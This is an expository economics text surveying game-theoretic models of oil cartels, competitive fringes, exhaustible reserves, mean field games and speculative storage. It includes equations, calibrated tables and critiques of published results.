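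A cartel with a lot of oil doesn't sell all of it this way. If buyers switch to a substitute at a price of $b$, the cartel plans to serve the whole market at the fringe's price, stop selling while the fringe sells, and then sell its remaining oil at a price just below $b$. It holds this oil back because its earlier sales affect $\lambda^f$. The fringe's price path must reach $b$ when the fringe runs out. The more oil the cartel sells along that path, the later the fringe runs out, and the lower the price has to be from the beginning.

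Once the first phase is over, the cartel has already earned its revenue from that phase. A lower price path can no longer reduce that revenue, so the cartel prefers to keep selling instead of stepping aside. The fringe can foresee this. Newbery (1981) named this problem "dynamic inconsistency" in this literature, in *Oil prices, cartels, and the problem of dynamic inconsistency*.

Even with binding promises, the equilibrium proved hard to derive correctly. Groot, Withagen and de Zeeuw (1992), in *Note on the Open-Loop von Stackelberg Equilibrium*, showed that the published equilibrium failed the conditions for an optimum and that the correct price path can jump. Newbery (1992), in *The Open-Loop von Stackelberg Equilibrium in the Cartel versus Fringe Model*, replied that simple principles work in some cases. They fail when the cartel sells both before and after the fringe, because moving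 oil between the two phases shifts the fringe's whole price path. If storage is cheap, traders can smooth out an upward jump by storing oil, but they can't smooth out a downward jump because they can't sell future oil early. Groot, Withagen and de Zeeuw gave a fuller account in *Open-loop von Stackelberg equilibrium in the cartel-versus-fringe model* (2000).

Requiring the cartel's strategy to be optimal from every combination of remaining stocks removes the inconsistency. *Strong Time-Consistency in the Cartel-versus-Fringe Model* derives a feedback equilibrium with this property for all combinations of costs. Elgersma, Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) add renewable substitutes in *On von Stackelberg Leadership in a Cartel-Fringe-Renewables' Model of Exhaustible Resource Extraction*. They find that either the cartel and the fringe both sell from the start or the cartel sells alone at first,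 depending on the stocks.

In *When OPEC Leads and the Fringe Follows*, Benchekroun, Elgersma and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of commitment by calibrating the model to the oil market, once with all of OPEC as the cartel and once with only Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The cartel's discounted profit, in trillions of dollars, is as follows.

| | All of OPEC | Three core members |
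|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 32.8 | 16.0 |
| Cartel and fringe choose at once | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| Cartel leads and can commit | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| Cartel leads but can't commit | 41.8 | 17.1 |

For the full cartel, the power to commit is worth 1.8 trillion dollars, or about 4% of its profit. Without that power, the cartel earns slightly less by leading than it would in the simultaneous game, because a leader that reconsiders at every moment is always tempted to expand at the fringe's expense and can't credibly keep to the extraction plan it would follow in that game. The difference of 0.1 trillion dollars is too small to take literally, but Benchekroun and colleagues find the same ranking for every fringe cost between the cartel's own cost and 46 dollars a barrel.

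The smaller cartel loses nothing by being unable to commit. It has so little oil that its best plan is to sell all of it first, at the fringe's price, and leave the rest of the market to the fringe. This plan is credible because the cartel has no oil left by the time it would be tempted to change it. The full cartel's plan is also credible if the fringe's costs are high enough, around 68 dollars a barrel, because the cartel then wants to sell early.

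### Many firms on one deposit

Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona change the fringe's outlook by changing who owns its oil. Their fringe firms have separate wells but pump from a common deposit of size $S^f$. Firm $i$ can extract at most $m_i$ a year, and the firms together at most $M^f$. The cartel has its own deposit, $S^c$. Marginal costs are constant, with $k^c < k^f$, and a renewable substitute caps the price:

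$$p = \min\{\alpha - \beta(q + Q),\ b\}, \qquad k^f < b < \alpha.$$

The cartel announces its extraction path first. Each firm then maximises its discounted profit.

A firm that leaves a barrel in the ground doesn't keep it, because the others will pump it out. The barrel is worth nothing to the firm tomorrow, so Hotelling's rule no longer applies. Each firm pumps at full capacity when the price is above $k^f$ and stops when it is below. The fringe's total output is therefore

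$$Q = \begin{cases} M^f & \text{if } q < \dfrac{\alpha-k^f}{\beta} - M^f,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } q \ge \dfrac{\alpha-k^f}{\beta}, \end{cases}$$

as long as its deposit lasts. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona report that no equilibrium exists for cartel outputs between these levels. In fact one does, as in the one-period market with constant costs: the firms supply just enough to hold the price at $k^f$, where each is indifferent. This doesn't help the cartel. The price is constant over that range, so its payoff is linear in its output and one end of the range is always at least as good as any point inside.

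The cartel chooses among three kinds of plan.

It can deter the fringe by pumping $(\alpha - k^f)/\beta$ a year, which holds the price at $k^f$ until its own oil runs out. Going below $k^f$ would only lose money if $2k^f - k^c \le \alpha$. The plan earns

$$\frac{(k^f-k^c)(\alpha-k^f)}{r\beta}\left(1 - e^{-r\beta S^c/(\alpha-k^f)}\right).$$

It can share the market. The fringe then pumps $M^f$ a year and runs out at $T^f = S^f/M^f$. After that the cartel sells alone at the capped price $b$, provided a monopolist would want to charge at least that much, or $2b - k^c \le \alpha$. While both are selling, an extra barrel sold now earns the cartel $\alpha - k^c - \beta M^f - 2\beta q$. A barrel kept back earns $b - k^c$ at the date $T^c$ when the cartel's oil runs out. Setting the first equal to the discounted value of the second gives

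$$q(t) = \frac{\alpha - k^c - \beta M^f - (b-k^c)\,e^{-r(T^c-t)}}{2\beta},$$

as long as the resulting price lies between $k^f$ and $b$.

Or it can wait, selling nothing until the fringe has emptied its deposit and then charging $b$. This is the extreme case of sharing, in which even the first barrel is worth more later:

$$\alpha - \beta M^f - k^c \ \le\ (b-k^c)\,e^{-rT^c}, \qquad T^c = \frac{S^f}{M^f} + \frac{\beta S^c}{\alpha-b}.$$

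The fringe must also have enough capacity to supply the whole market at the price $b$, that is, $M^f \ge (\alpha-b)/\beta$. With a smaller fringe, some buyers willing to pay $b$ would go without oil, and the cartel could serve them without lowering the price. The cartel can never get more than $b$, so it gains nothing by delaying these sales.

The benchmark has $\alpha = 225.5$, $\beta = 4.3$, $b = 102.5$, $k^c = 18$, $k^f = 62.5$ and an interest rate of 2.8%. The cartel owns 1,212 billion barrels and the fringe owns 619.5 billion. A fringe capacity of 28 billion barrels a year reproduces the published profits from deterring and from waiting.

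| | First phase | Second phase | Cartel profit (trillion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter | Cartel sells 37.9 a year at 62.5 for 32 years | Fringe alone | 35.6 |
| Share | Cartel's sales fall from 8.2 to 6.6 a year over 22 years; price rises from 69.7 to 76.7 | Cartel sells 28.6 a year at 102.5 for 37 years | 36.6 |
| Wait | Fringe alone for 22 years | Cartel sells 28.6 a year at 102.5 for 42 years | 32.3 |

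Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona give a much higher profit for sharing, about 53.5 trillion dollars, and conclude that it is the most profitable option by a wide margin. But their formula omits the fringe's output from the calculation of the cartel's price while both are selling, and it discounts the value of a saved barrel twice. The table's row for sharing corrects both errors.

The correction lowers the minimum fringe cost at which deterrence beats sharing from 87 dollars a barrel in the published comparison to 64 dollars. At the original cost, an interest rate of 3% is also enough to make deterrence better. The benchmark is therefore very close to the point where the cartel would switch from sharing the market to shutting its rivals out for a generation. With the fringe cost of 39 dollars in Benchekroun and colleagues' newer calibration, sharing is clearly better, because deterrence would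 earn only 17.7 trillion dollars.

Waiting is the best plan only for a very patient cartel. At an interest rate of 0.2%, it is best if the fringe can pump at least 31 billion barrels a year, but not so much that the price falls below the fringe's own costs. At 2.8%, waiting is not the best plan at any fringe capacity in that range. The published analysis puts the threshold at 25.5 billion for the 0.2% rate, but at that capacity buyers would take another 3.1 billion barrels a year at the capped price, and the cartel would do better to sell to them.

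The sharing plan ends with a price jump from 76.7 to 102.5 on the day the fringe runs out. Anyone with a storage tank would buy just before that day and sell just after, as Newbery pointed out for upward jumps in general. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona leave storage out, arguing that its capacity is small compared with extraction.

The paper also proves that open-loop and feedback strategies lead to the same outcome in its model. Because the deposit is common, the small firms respond only to today's price. The cartel therefore can't influence them by promising future output, and it has no such promise to break. It still has to move first at each moment, but it doesn't need to commit years ahead.

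That result depends on firms being unable to save their oil. This is realistic for neighbouring wells on one reservoir, where oil that one firm leaves in the ground can flow to another's well, but not for OPEC's competitors as a group. A Norwegian producer, for example, keeps the oil it leaves in the ground, so it can wait for a better price and has to judge whether the cartel will do what it has announced.

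## How do small producers with finite reserves compete with one large rival?

In *Fracking, Renewables & Mean Field Games* (2017), Chan and Sircar reverse the roles. OPEC's members become the minor players, a continuum of producers with cheap oil and finite reserves. The major player is a single producer, such as the American shale industry or solar power, whose energy costs more but never runs out. Sircar calls this a "Major-Minor player game" in the 2018 lecture slides *Game Theoretic Models for Energy Production*.

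The model's roles are odd for oil, since many separate companies produce shale oil, while OPEC's members meet to set quotas. But the model does isolate how a producer that can run out of oil behaves when its rival can't, which the capacity market left out.

### When the costly producer stays out

The one-period version again uses the own-output convention. A small producer with output $q$ and unit cost $c(x)$ receives the price $1 - q - Q - \hat q$, where $Q$ is the small producers' average output and $\hat q$ is the rival's output. The rival has unit cost $c_0$ and receives the price $1 - \hat q - Q$.

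Everyone chooses at once. If all produce, the best responses are

$$q(x) = \frac{1 - Q - \hat q - c(x)}{2}, \qquad \hat q = \frac{1 - Q - c_0}{2}.$$

Averaging the first over the small producers, with $\langle c\rangle$ for their average cost, gives $Q = (1 - \hat q - \langle c\rangle)/3$. Putting in the rival's response then gives

$$Q = \frac{1 + c_0 - 2\langle c\rangle}{5}, \qquad \hat q = \frac{2 - 3c_0 + \langle c\rangle}{5}.$$

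The second formula reaches zero at

$$c_0 = \frac{2 + \langle c\rangle}{3}.$$

The rival produces nothing if its unit cost is at or above the price its first unit would sell for, and Chan and Sircar then call it blockaded. Without the rival, the small producers supply $(1 - \langle c\rangle)/3$, which makes that price $(2 + \langle c\rangle)/3$. If their oil costs nothing to extract, the rival needs a unit cost below 2/3 to enter.

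In Chan and Sircar's model, the rival treats the small producers' output as fixed when choosing its own. If it instead moved first and accounted for their response, it would produce $(2 + \langle c\rangle - 3c_0)/4$ once it entered, which is more than in their model. It would still enter at the same cost, because at that point it has no existing sales on which to lose revenue.

### Adding reserves

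In the dynamic version, extraction is free and each small producer has reserves $X_t$ that follow

$$dX_t = -q_t\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t$$

until they reach zero. The producer then leaves the market for good. Mathematicians call this absorption, and it shrinks the population over time. The noise stands for errors in estimating what is underground. In the formulas below, $c$ is the rival's unit cost, and all producers' goods are equally close substitutes, as in Chan and Sircar's simulations.

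Let $v(t,x)$ be the value function of a small producer with reserves $x$, and $g(t)$ that of the rival. With discount rate $r$, they satisfy

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2} + \max_{q\ge0}\, q\Big(1 - q - Q - \hat q - \frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\Big) = rv, \qquad v(t,0) = 0,$$

$$g'(t) + \max_{\hat q\ge0}\, \hat q\,(1 - \hat q - Q - c) = rg.$$

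The density $m(t,x)$ of reserves follows the Kolmogorov equation

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}(qm) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial x^2},$$

and $Q(t) = \int q\,m\,dx$ counts only producers who still have oil. Once they have all run out, the rival is a monopolist and earns $(1-c)^2/4$ per unit of time.

With $v_x = \partial v/\partial x$ again for the value of one more barrel in the ground, the output rules are

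- $q = \tfrac12(1 - Q - v_x)$ and $\hat q = 0$ while $Q \ge 1 - c$, when the rival is blockaded;
- $q = \tfrac14(1 + c - Q - 2v_x)$ and $\hat q = \tfrac12(1 - Q - c)$ once $Q$ has fallen below $1 - c$.

The rival's value depends only on time, because it has no reserves or capacity that today's output could change. If it produced more than expected today, the small producers would therefore have nothing new to respond to tomorrow. So the rival does best by taking their behavior as given, whether they follow open-loop plans or feedback rules. These two cases give the same result here, although they differ greatly in the capacity market. The rival might do better only if it could commit in advance.

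### Computing the path

Chan and Sircar solve the equations by repeated guessing. They start from the path of $Q$ that would result if each small producer were a monopolist in a market of its own. Given a guess for $Q$, they

1. compute the rival's output, $\hat q = \tfrac12\max(1 - Q - c,\,0)$;
2. solve the small producers' HJB equation for $v$, which gives their output rule;
3. move the reserves forward in time under that rule, and average the resulting output to get the next guess.

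The model describes reserves by the share of producers with more than $x$ left, rather than by a density, because this share is well defined even when a group of producers has identical reserves.

The guesses typically converge within ten rounds, though Chan and Sircar don't prove that they always do, and the same kind of iteration diverged in the two-year game of expanding firms. The one-period market suggests why it works here. If a guess for $Q$ is too high by 1, the next one is too low by 1/2 when the rival is blockaded and by 1/4 when it isn't, so the errors alternate in sign but shrink quickly. This calculation ignores the response of $v_x$ in the dynamic game.

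The simulations have no noise, a discount rate of 0.2 and initial reserves spread between 0 and 1 with an average of 1/3 (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 4). With $c = 0.9$, the rival produces nothing until about $t = 1.5$, when the small producers have drawn down their reserves and cut their output enough for the price to cover the rival's cost.

Chan and Sircar then vary the rival's cost $c$. The rival never produces at $c = 1$. As $c$ falls from 1, the small producers' initial output first rises, then falls again when the rival's cost becomes low. They interpret the rise as a strategy by the small producers to keep the rival out. On this basis, they offer the model as an explanation of OPEC's decision in November 2014 not to cut output as shale expanded.

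### What a saved barrel is worth

A negligible producer can't keep anyone out of the market. If it pumps more, it uses up its own reserves without changing the rival's price. Each small producer in the model takes the path of $\hat q$ as given, just as it takes $Q$, so something other than an attempt to keep competitors out must be raising the small producers' output.

While the rival is blockaded, the small producers' rule is $q = \tfrac12(1 - Q - v_x)$, and the rival's cost can affect them only through $v_x$. Graewe and colleagues show how to calculate $v_x$ in the game without noise or a rival. In that game, $v_x$ grows at the rate $r$, by Hotelling's rule, until the producer runs out at time $\tau$, when $v_x$ equals the price of the producer's last barrel.

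They also find a formula for how long reserves last. If $S(y)$ is the share of producers who start with more than $y$, and $\varepsilon$ measures how closely their goods compete, then a producer who starts with $x$ runs out at the time $\tau$ that solves

$$\tau - \frac{1 - e^{-r\tau}}{r} = 2x + \varepsilon\int_0^x S(y)\,dy.$$

Competition makes the right side larger and so prolongs extraction. In one of their examples, half the producers start with reserves of 50 and half with 100, the interest rate is 2% and $\varepsilon = 2$. The poorer half runs out after about 250 years and the richer half after about 400. Even as their own reserves shrink, the richer producers raise output from about 0.25 to 0.32 over the first 250 years, in step with their competitors' decline, and only then begin to cut.

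The same argument works with the rival present. The value of a saved barrel becomes

$$v_x = e^{-r(\tau - t)}\big(1 - Q(\tau) - \hat q(\tau)\big),$$

and if the rival is producing by time $\tau$, the bracket equals $\tfrac12(1 + c - Q(\tau))$. A cheaper rival lowers the price of the last barrel. This makes oil less worth saving, and so the producers sell more of it now.

### Deterrence or impatience?

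In a simplified case, every small producer starts with the same reserves, 1/3, and $r$ is still 0.2. They then all run out at the same time, and the equations can be solved by hand.

| Rival's cost | Initial value of a saved barrel | Small producers' initial output | Rival starts producing | Small producers run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.493 | 0.169 | never | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.485 | 0.172 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
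| 0.82 | 0.464 | 0.178 | at once | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.388 | 0.165 | at once | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.256 | 0.137 | at once | 4.3 |

In Chan and Sircar's simulations, the small producers' initial output rises and then falls as the rival's cost decreases. It peaks at the highest cost at which the rival can enter the market from the start. Below that cost, saved barrels continue to lose value, which encourages the small producers to sell more now, but the rival also takes some of their current sales, and this second effect is stronger.

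At a cost of 0.9, the rise from 0.169 to 0.172 comes entirely from the drop in the value of a saved barrel. Deterrence plays no part. If a government required the rival to deliver exactly its equilibrium output at every date, whatever anyone else did, nobody could deter it, but every small producer would still face the same prices and make the same choices.

The extra output slightly delays the rival's entry. A rival with a cost of 0.9 enters at time 1.83, but would enter at 1.75 if the small producers kept to the path they follow when $c = 1$. However, no producer pumps more in order to delay the rival.

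Another model in the same paper supports this explanation. There, the small producers have no separate rival. When their oil runs out, they switch to an alternative source of their own, with unit cost $c$. One more barrel at the point of exhaustion then saves exactly $c$. For small $c$, with a discount rate of 0.2 and reserves that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, their initial output is about

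$$\tfrac13 - 0.21\,c.$$

Cutting the cost of the alternative from 0.4 to 0.2 raises initial output from 0.25 to 0.29, even though there is no competitor to keep out. Economists call a version of this effect the green paradox, in which the prospect of cheap clean energy can lead owners of fossil fuels to sell faster.

The one-period model doesn't support deterrence either. As long as the rival's cost is above the threshold, the small producers supply what they would if the rival didn't exist. Chan and Sircar describe them as choosing not to cut output so that the rival stays blockaded, but at those costs they have no reason to cut. Deterrence usually means giving up some profit now to keep a competitor out, and only a player large enough to affect the competitor's decision can do it. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona's cartel does this when it holds the price at the fringe's cost.

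The model explains why OPEC's members might have pumped more in 2014 even without coordination, if they came to expect lower prices for their last barrels. But the effect looks small. In the simplified case, the price available to the rival falls by only about 1% as its cost drops from 1 to 0.82, whereas Chan and Sircar set out to explain a fall of more than half in the price of crude.

### Finding more oil

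So far reserves can only shrink. Michael Ludkovski and Xuwei Yang, in *Mean Field Game Approach to Production and Exploration of Exhaustible Commodities*, let producers search for more. A producer who explores with effort $a$ makes discoveries at random, at the rate $\lambda a$, and each discovery adds one unit to its reserves. In their main example, effort costs $0.1a + a^2/2$, extraction has a cost of the same form, and all producers take a single price $p$ as given. The best choices are

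$$q = p - 0.1 - \frac{\partial v}{\partial x}, \qquad a = \lambda\big(v(t,x+1) - v(t,x)\big) - 0.1,$$

or zero where these are negative. Producers with large reserves pump more and explore less. Beyond some level of reserves they stop exploring, because another discovery would be worth less than the effort.

A producer that runs out of oil has nothing to sell but can keep exploring for more, so its value at zero reserves is positive. Because all such producers have exactly zero reserves, the distribution has a point mass at zero, and the equations have to track this group separately.

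Ludkovski and Yang also solve their game by iteration. In each round, they move their price guess only halfway to the price it leads to, the same fix that worked for the expanding firms. Their example converges in four rounds.

Exploration makes the oil last much longer. In the example, initial reserves lie between 0 and 10, the highest possible price is 5, and the success rate $\lambda$ falls steadily from 1 to zero at $t = 40$. Without exploration, all reserves are gone by about $t = 10.5$. With exploration, fewer than a tenth of producers are out of oil at $t = 10$, and the last reserves run out at about $t = 41$. Total output with exploration is at least as high at every date as without it. As in the game with the rival, the prospect of new discoveries makes a saved barrel less valuable, so producers sell more of what they have.

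If the success rate stays constant, the market can settle into a state where discoveries replace what is sold. Individual producers still run out of oil and find more, but total reserves, output and price stop changing. With $\lambda = 1$, total reserves level off at about 1.9. A higher success rate raises total output, but it increases exploration effort only when oil is hard to find and reduces it when oil is easy to find.

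Chan and Sircar study a similar steady state more briefly. In both papers the explorers face no large rival. If one were added, exploration should strengthen the blockade against it, because discoveries keep the explorers' output high and the rival can enter only after that output has fallen.

### Which of these games have an equilibrium?

Chan and Sircar computed solutions to their equations before anyone had proved that solutions existed. Carmona's *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* (2020) credits their work with prompting the first general proof, in Graber and Bensoussan's *Existence and uniqueness of solutions for Bertrand and Cournot mean field games* (2015). Much of the proof shows that the average value of a saved barrel, through which the producers affect one another, can't grow without limit.

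Chan and Sircar cite this theorem as validating their simulations, but it covers a different case. It assumes noise, a fixed final date, an upper limit on reserves and no large rival, and it guarantees a single solution only if the producers' goods are weak enough substitutes. The simulations include the large rival, leave out noise and use closely competing goods.

Later work removed several of these limits but still left out the large rival. *On mean field games models for exhaustible commodities trade*, by Jameson Graber and Charafeddine Mouzouni, requires output to be non-negative and allows groups of producers to start with identical reserves. It proves that the solution is an approximate Nash equilibrium for finitely many producers, but not how fast the error shrinks. Graber, Ignazio and Neufeld (2020), in *Nonlocal Bertrand and Cournot Mean Field Games with General Nonlinear Demand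 Schedule*, replace the straight demand line with general curves, but their uniqueness result again requires the producers' goods to be weak substitutes. *Mean Field Games with monotonous interactions through the law of states* (2020) obtains existence and uniqueness from a monotonicity condition, for a version in which reserves can take any real value. In 2023, Graber and Sircar followed with a master equation for producers who can run out, according to the references in *Some Remarks on the Asymptotic Behavior of Mean Field Games of Controls* (2026).

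The theorem of Graewe and colleagues does reach part of Chan and Sircar's game. It needs no noise, and it proves that there is one equilibrium among those in which output changes without jumps and doesn't fall too fast. If the rival's cost is at most 2/3, the small producers can never supply enough to shut it out. Substituting its output rule into the price gives a small producer

$$\frac{1+c}{2} - q - \frac{Q}{2}.$$

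After a change of units, this is a game without a rival, with $\varepsilon = 1/2$. At a cost of 1 or more, the rival never produces, so the theorem applies directly. At costs between 2/3 and 1, the rival may be shut out at first and enter later. The calculation behind the table constructs an equilibrium in this range for identical producers. The theorems described here don't cover this range when producers have different reserves, as in the simulation at a cost of 0.9. They also don't cover exploration, for which Ludkovski and Yang list existence and uniqueness as open problems.

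## Why might a cartel suddenly flood the market?

In Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona's model, the cartel can hold the price down for 32 years to keep its rivals out. Analysts usually want to explain much more abrupt collapses, such as the fall from about $100 to $40 a barrel within months around the start of 2015. In *A class of short-term models for the oil industry addressing speculative storage*, Achdou, Bertucci and colleagues (2020) trace these collapses to traders who buy oil, store it and sell it later. In their model, a cartel facing such traders does best by alternating between scarcity and glut.

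### A fringe short of credit

In this model, the fringe's output grows when the price is high and shrinks when it is low. Achdou and colleagues justify this by pointing to small producers' limited access to credit. Lenders avoid small producers because their projects are long and risky, so these producers invest mostly out of their own cash flow. Below some price they have nothing to invest, and above it their investment rises linearly with the price.

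Small producers also raise one another's costs when they all invest at once, because the capacity they add grows only with the square root of what they spend. If $300 billion a year adds 30 billion barrels of capacity, $600 billion adds 42 billion, so the second $300 billion buys capacity at $24 a barrel instead of $10. A cartel can therefore enjoy a high price for some time before its rivals catch up, while a low price quickly stops their expansion.

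Two numbers describe the market. One is $z$, the fringe's output, and the other is $k$, the amount of oil that traders hold. Both are shares of the world's annual demand. With the parameters of the main simulation, and apart from small disturbances, the fringe's output follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = b(k,p) = 0.0008\,(p - 62.5) + 0.01\left(1 - \frac{2k}{0.05}\right).$$

At a price of $100, the first term adds 3 percentage points of world demand a year. The second term approximates the effect of construction delays. Storage is usually empty after a period of high prices, when wells that firms started earlier are still coming into use, so the fringe grows a little even if the price has slipped. When storage is full, the fringe shrinks a little even if the price has recovered somewhat. The break-even price is therefore $50 with empty storage and $75 with full storage.

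Buyers want $D(p) = 1 - \epsilon p$, with $\epsilon = 0.0004$, so a price rise of $1 cuts demand by only 0.04%. Whatever the cartel and the fringe produce beyond that goes into storage:

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = q + z - D(p), \qquad 0 \le k \le k_{\max}.$$

### The traders' price

Suppose storage is partly full and storing oil is free. If the price is $60 and interest is 10% a year, a trader will hold a barrel only if the price should reach about $66 in a year. If traders expected $70, they would all buy now and push today's price up to $63. If they expected $63, they would sell until today's price fell to $57. With a storage cost of $g(k)$ per barrel per year, the price must therefore satisfy

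$$p_t = \mathbb E\big[e^{-r\,dt}\,p_{t+dt}\big] - g(k)\,dt.$$

Without noise this means $dp/dt = rp + g(k)$. Since the price depends on the state of the market, $p = p(k,z)$, the chain rule turns the condition into

$$\big(q + z - D(p)\big)\frac{\partial p}{\partial k} + b(k,p)\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = rp + g(k).$$

The cartel produces at a cost of $c$ a barrel. It also pays a penalty for straying from a target market share $q_0$, which stands in for its limited spare capacity and its long-run contest with the fringe. If $U(k,z)$ is its value function, then over a short time $dt$

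$$U(k,z) = \max_q\left\{\Big[(p-c)q - \frac{\theta}{2}(q-q_0)^2\Big]dt + (1 - r\,dt)\,U(k+dk,\,z+dz)\right\}.$$

Expanding the last term and dividing by $dt$ gives the HJB equation

$$rU = \max_q\left\{(p-c)q - \frac{\theta}{2}(q-q_0)^2 + \big(q+z-D(p)\big)\frac{\partial U}{\partial k}\right\} + b(k,p)\frac{\partial U}{\partial z},$$

and the best output is

$$q = q_0 + \frac{1}{\theta}\Big(p - c + \frac{\partial U}{\partial k}\Big).$$

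While storage is partly full, the cartel can't move today's price, because traders store any extra barrels and replace any missing ones from their tanks. If the tanks hold 2.5% of annual demand, traders can cover a cut of 1% of world demand for two and a half years. The cartel can affect only later prices, by changing how much oil is in storage. The derivative $\partial U/\partial k$ captures this effect and is negative when the stored oil will compete with the cartel's own.

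### When the tanks are empty or full

Traders can't sell oil they don't have, so once storage is empty, the same cut of 1% of world demand immediately raises the price by $25. The cartel's output is then $q = D(p) - z$, so choosing an output is the same as choosing a price.

One restriction remains. If the price were about to rise faster than $rp + g$, traders would start buying, and storage wouldn't stay empty. The cartel therefore compares two options. It can keep storage empty, which earns it

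$$B = \max_p\left\{(p-c)\big(D(p)-z\big) - \frac{\theta}{2}\big(D(p)-z-q_0\big)^2 + b(0,p)\frac{\partial U}{\partial z}\right\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad b(0,p)\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} \le rp + g(0),$$

or it can let storage fill and accept the traders' price. Writing $A$ for the value of the right-hand side of the HJB equation in that case, the condition at $k=0$ is $rU = \max(A,B)$. A second condition of the same kind applies when storage is full. Traders then can't buy any more, so the cartel can push the price down by producing more, as long as the price keeps rising at least as fast as $rp+g$. If it rose more slowly, traders would sell.

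The term with $\partial U/\partial z$ holds down the cartel's price. Suppose the fringe's output were fixed at 58% of demand, so that a high price attracted no new wells. With the simulation's parameters, a cartel facing empty storage would then charge $177. In the full model, that price would make the fringe grow by 10 percentage points a year.

Achdou and colleagues believe that these boundary conditions are new, and they can analyse them only in part. For the version with constant fringe output, they assume that the price near empty storage has the form $p_0 - \text{constant}\times k^m$ and find that $m$ must be $\tfrac12$ when storage is being drawn down. Storage then falls at a rate proportional to $\sqrt k$, so the tanks can run dry. If $dk/dt = -C\sqrt k$, they are empty after a time $2\sqrt{k}/C$, whereas a rate proportional to $k$ would never quite empty them.

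### The simulation

| | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate $r$ | 0.1 a year | Calibrated in the group's long-term oil model |
| Target share of the cartel $q_0$ | 42% of demand | Same |
| Cartel's production cost $c$ | $10 a barrel | Same |
| Fall in demand per dollar $\epsilon$ | 0.04% | Same |
| Fringe's response to the price | 0.08 points a year per dollar | Same |
| Storage capacity $k_{\max}$ | 5% of annual demand | Guess |
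| Delay term in the fringe's growth | up to 1 point a year | Guess |
| Penalty $\theta$ | 10,000 | Guess |
| Storage cost $g$ | zero | Guess |

Achdou and colleagues solve the two equations on a grid with 200 steps each in $k$ and $z$. They start with a guess for $U$ and $p$ and repeatedly make tiny adjustments to both until they stop changing. Since they expected jumps in the solution, they approximate each slope from the side towards which the market is moving, so that jumps don't cause false oscillations. They also rewrite the term $b\,\partial p/\partial z$ as the derivative of a flow, a standard way to compute a jump's location correctly.

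The cartel's best output jumps at a line across the $(k,z)$ plane. It is much higher just above the line, where the fringe is larger, than just below, and the price drops abruptly there. The jump is largest when storage is empty and disappears when storage is full. In Delarue and Mou's theorem, noise on the major player's state prevents this discontinuous response.

The condition $rU = \max(A,B)$ helps explain the sudden rise in output. The cartel chooses the better of two plans, keeping storage empty or letting it fill. As the fringe grows, the high-price plan of keeping storage empty gradually loses value until the two plans are worth the same. Beyond that point the cartel switches, and its output jumps because the plans call for very different outputs.

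### Four phases of a cycle

From the computed rules, Achdou and colleagues trace the market's path without noise. It soon settles into a cycle of about 7.5 years.

| Phase | Approximate length | Storage | Cartel's output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 0.5 years | Empty | Low | High, set by the cartel |
| Filling | 2 years | Rising | Jumps up, then eases | Crashes, then recovers at about 10% a year |
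| Full tanks | 1.5 years | Full | Rises again | Low, set by the cartel |
| Draining | 3.5 years | Falling | Reduced | Rising |

When oil is scarce, the cartel sells at high prices, and its rivals use their cash to drill. Eventually the cartel wants a lower price to stop them. If it raised output only a little, traders would buy oil to sell when the price recovered, which would limit the fall in price. According to Achdou and colleagues, the cartel therefore raises output abruptly, so that the period of low prices doesn't last too long.

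Another reason the crash happens when the tanks are empty is that traders who foresaw it would otherwise sell their stored oil beforehand and bring the price down early. A sudden crash is therefore possible only when they have none left to sell.

While the tanks fill, the traders' condition determines the price. Once they are full, the cartel can raise output again without anyone storing the excess, and it keeps the price low until the fringe has shrunk enough. Then it cuts output, and buyers use up the stored oil until the tanks are empty and the cartel can hold the price high again.

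We can estimate the size of the price swing from the model's rules alone. Ignoring noise, the price must rise by at least 10% a year while traders hold oil. They hold it for about seven years of the 7.5-year cycle, so the price at least doubles between the crash and the next scarcity. The fringe must end each cycle where it started, which requires an average price slightly above $62.50. If the price rises at this minimum rate and then stays level during scarcity, it goes from about $43 to about $86. The fringe's output swings by roughly 5 percentage points of world demand.

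When the price crashes by $43, consumption rises by 1.7 points, and filling the tanks in two years takes another 2.5 points a year on average. The cartel therefore has to raise its output by at least 4 points, about a tenth of what it normally produces. Achdou and colleagues put OPEC's spare capacity at 3% to 5%, so the plan would use most of it. The model has no upper limit on output, only the penalty.

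They changed the assumptions about storage in a second simulation, with a capacity of 7% of annual demand and a cost of

$$g(k) = 10\left(\frac{k}{0.07}\right)^3$$

dollars per barrel per year. Half-full tanks then cost $1.25 a barrel and full tanks $10. At a price of $50, traders would fill the last tank only if they expected a rise of $15 within a year instead of $5. Storage never fills up, and the phase of full tanks disappears, but the cycle and the sudden flood remain. The cartel's power over the price when storage is empty therefore seems to matter more for the cycle than its power when storage is full.

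Achdou and colleagues say that the main features seem robust to the choice of parameters. But they report only these two simulations, and in both they kept the noise below its real level to make the mechanism visible. Even so, the noise they list for the fringe's output has a standard deviation of 1.4 points over a year, which isn't small compared with a swing of 5 points. In a noisy market, a disturbance could push the fringe across the line early or keep it below the line for years.

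### What happened in 2015 and 2020?

Achdou and colleagues explain the events of 2015 as OPEC's attempt to win back the market share it had lost to the shale boom since 2009. In the model, the flood is aimed at every competitor because it works by lowering the price they all receive, although many observers saw it as an attack on American shale producers.

In 2020 the pandemic cut world demand by 10% to 15%. Since $z$ is the fringe's output divided by demand, it rose even without an increase in the fringe's output. For example, a share of 58% becomes 64% when demand falls by a tenth. That put the market above the line, where the cartel's best response is to produce more immediately. Saudi Arabia and Russia had just fallen out over production cuts, and output did rise while demand was collapsing. Storage filled, the price briefly went negative, investment stopped, and OPEC then cut production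 deeply. Achdou and colleagues interpret this as the same cycle, only much faster.

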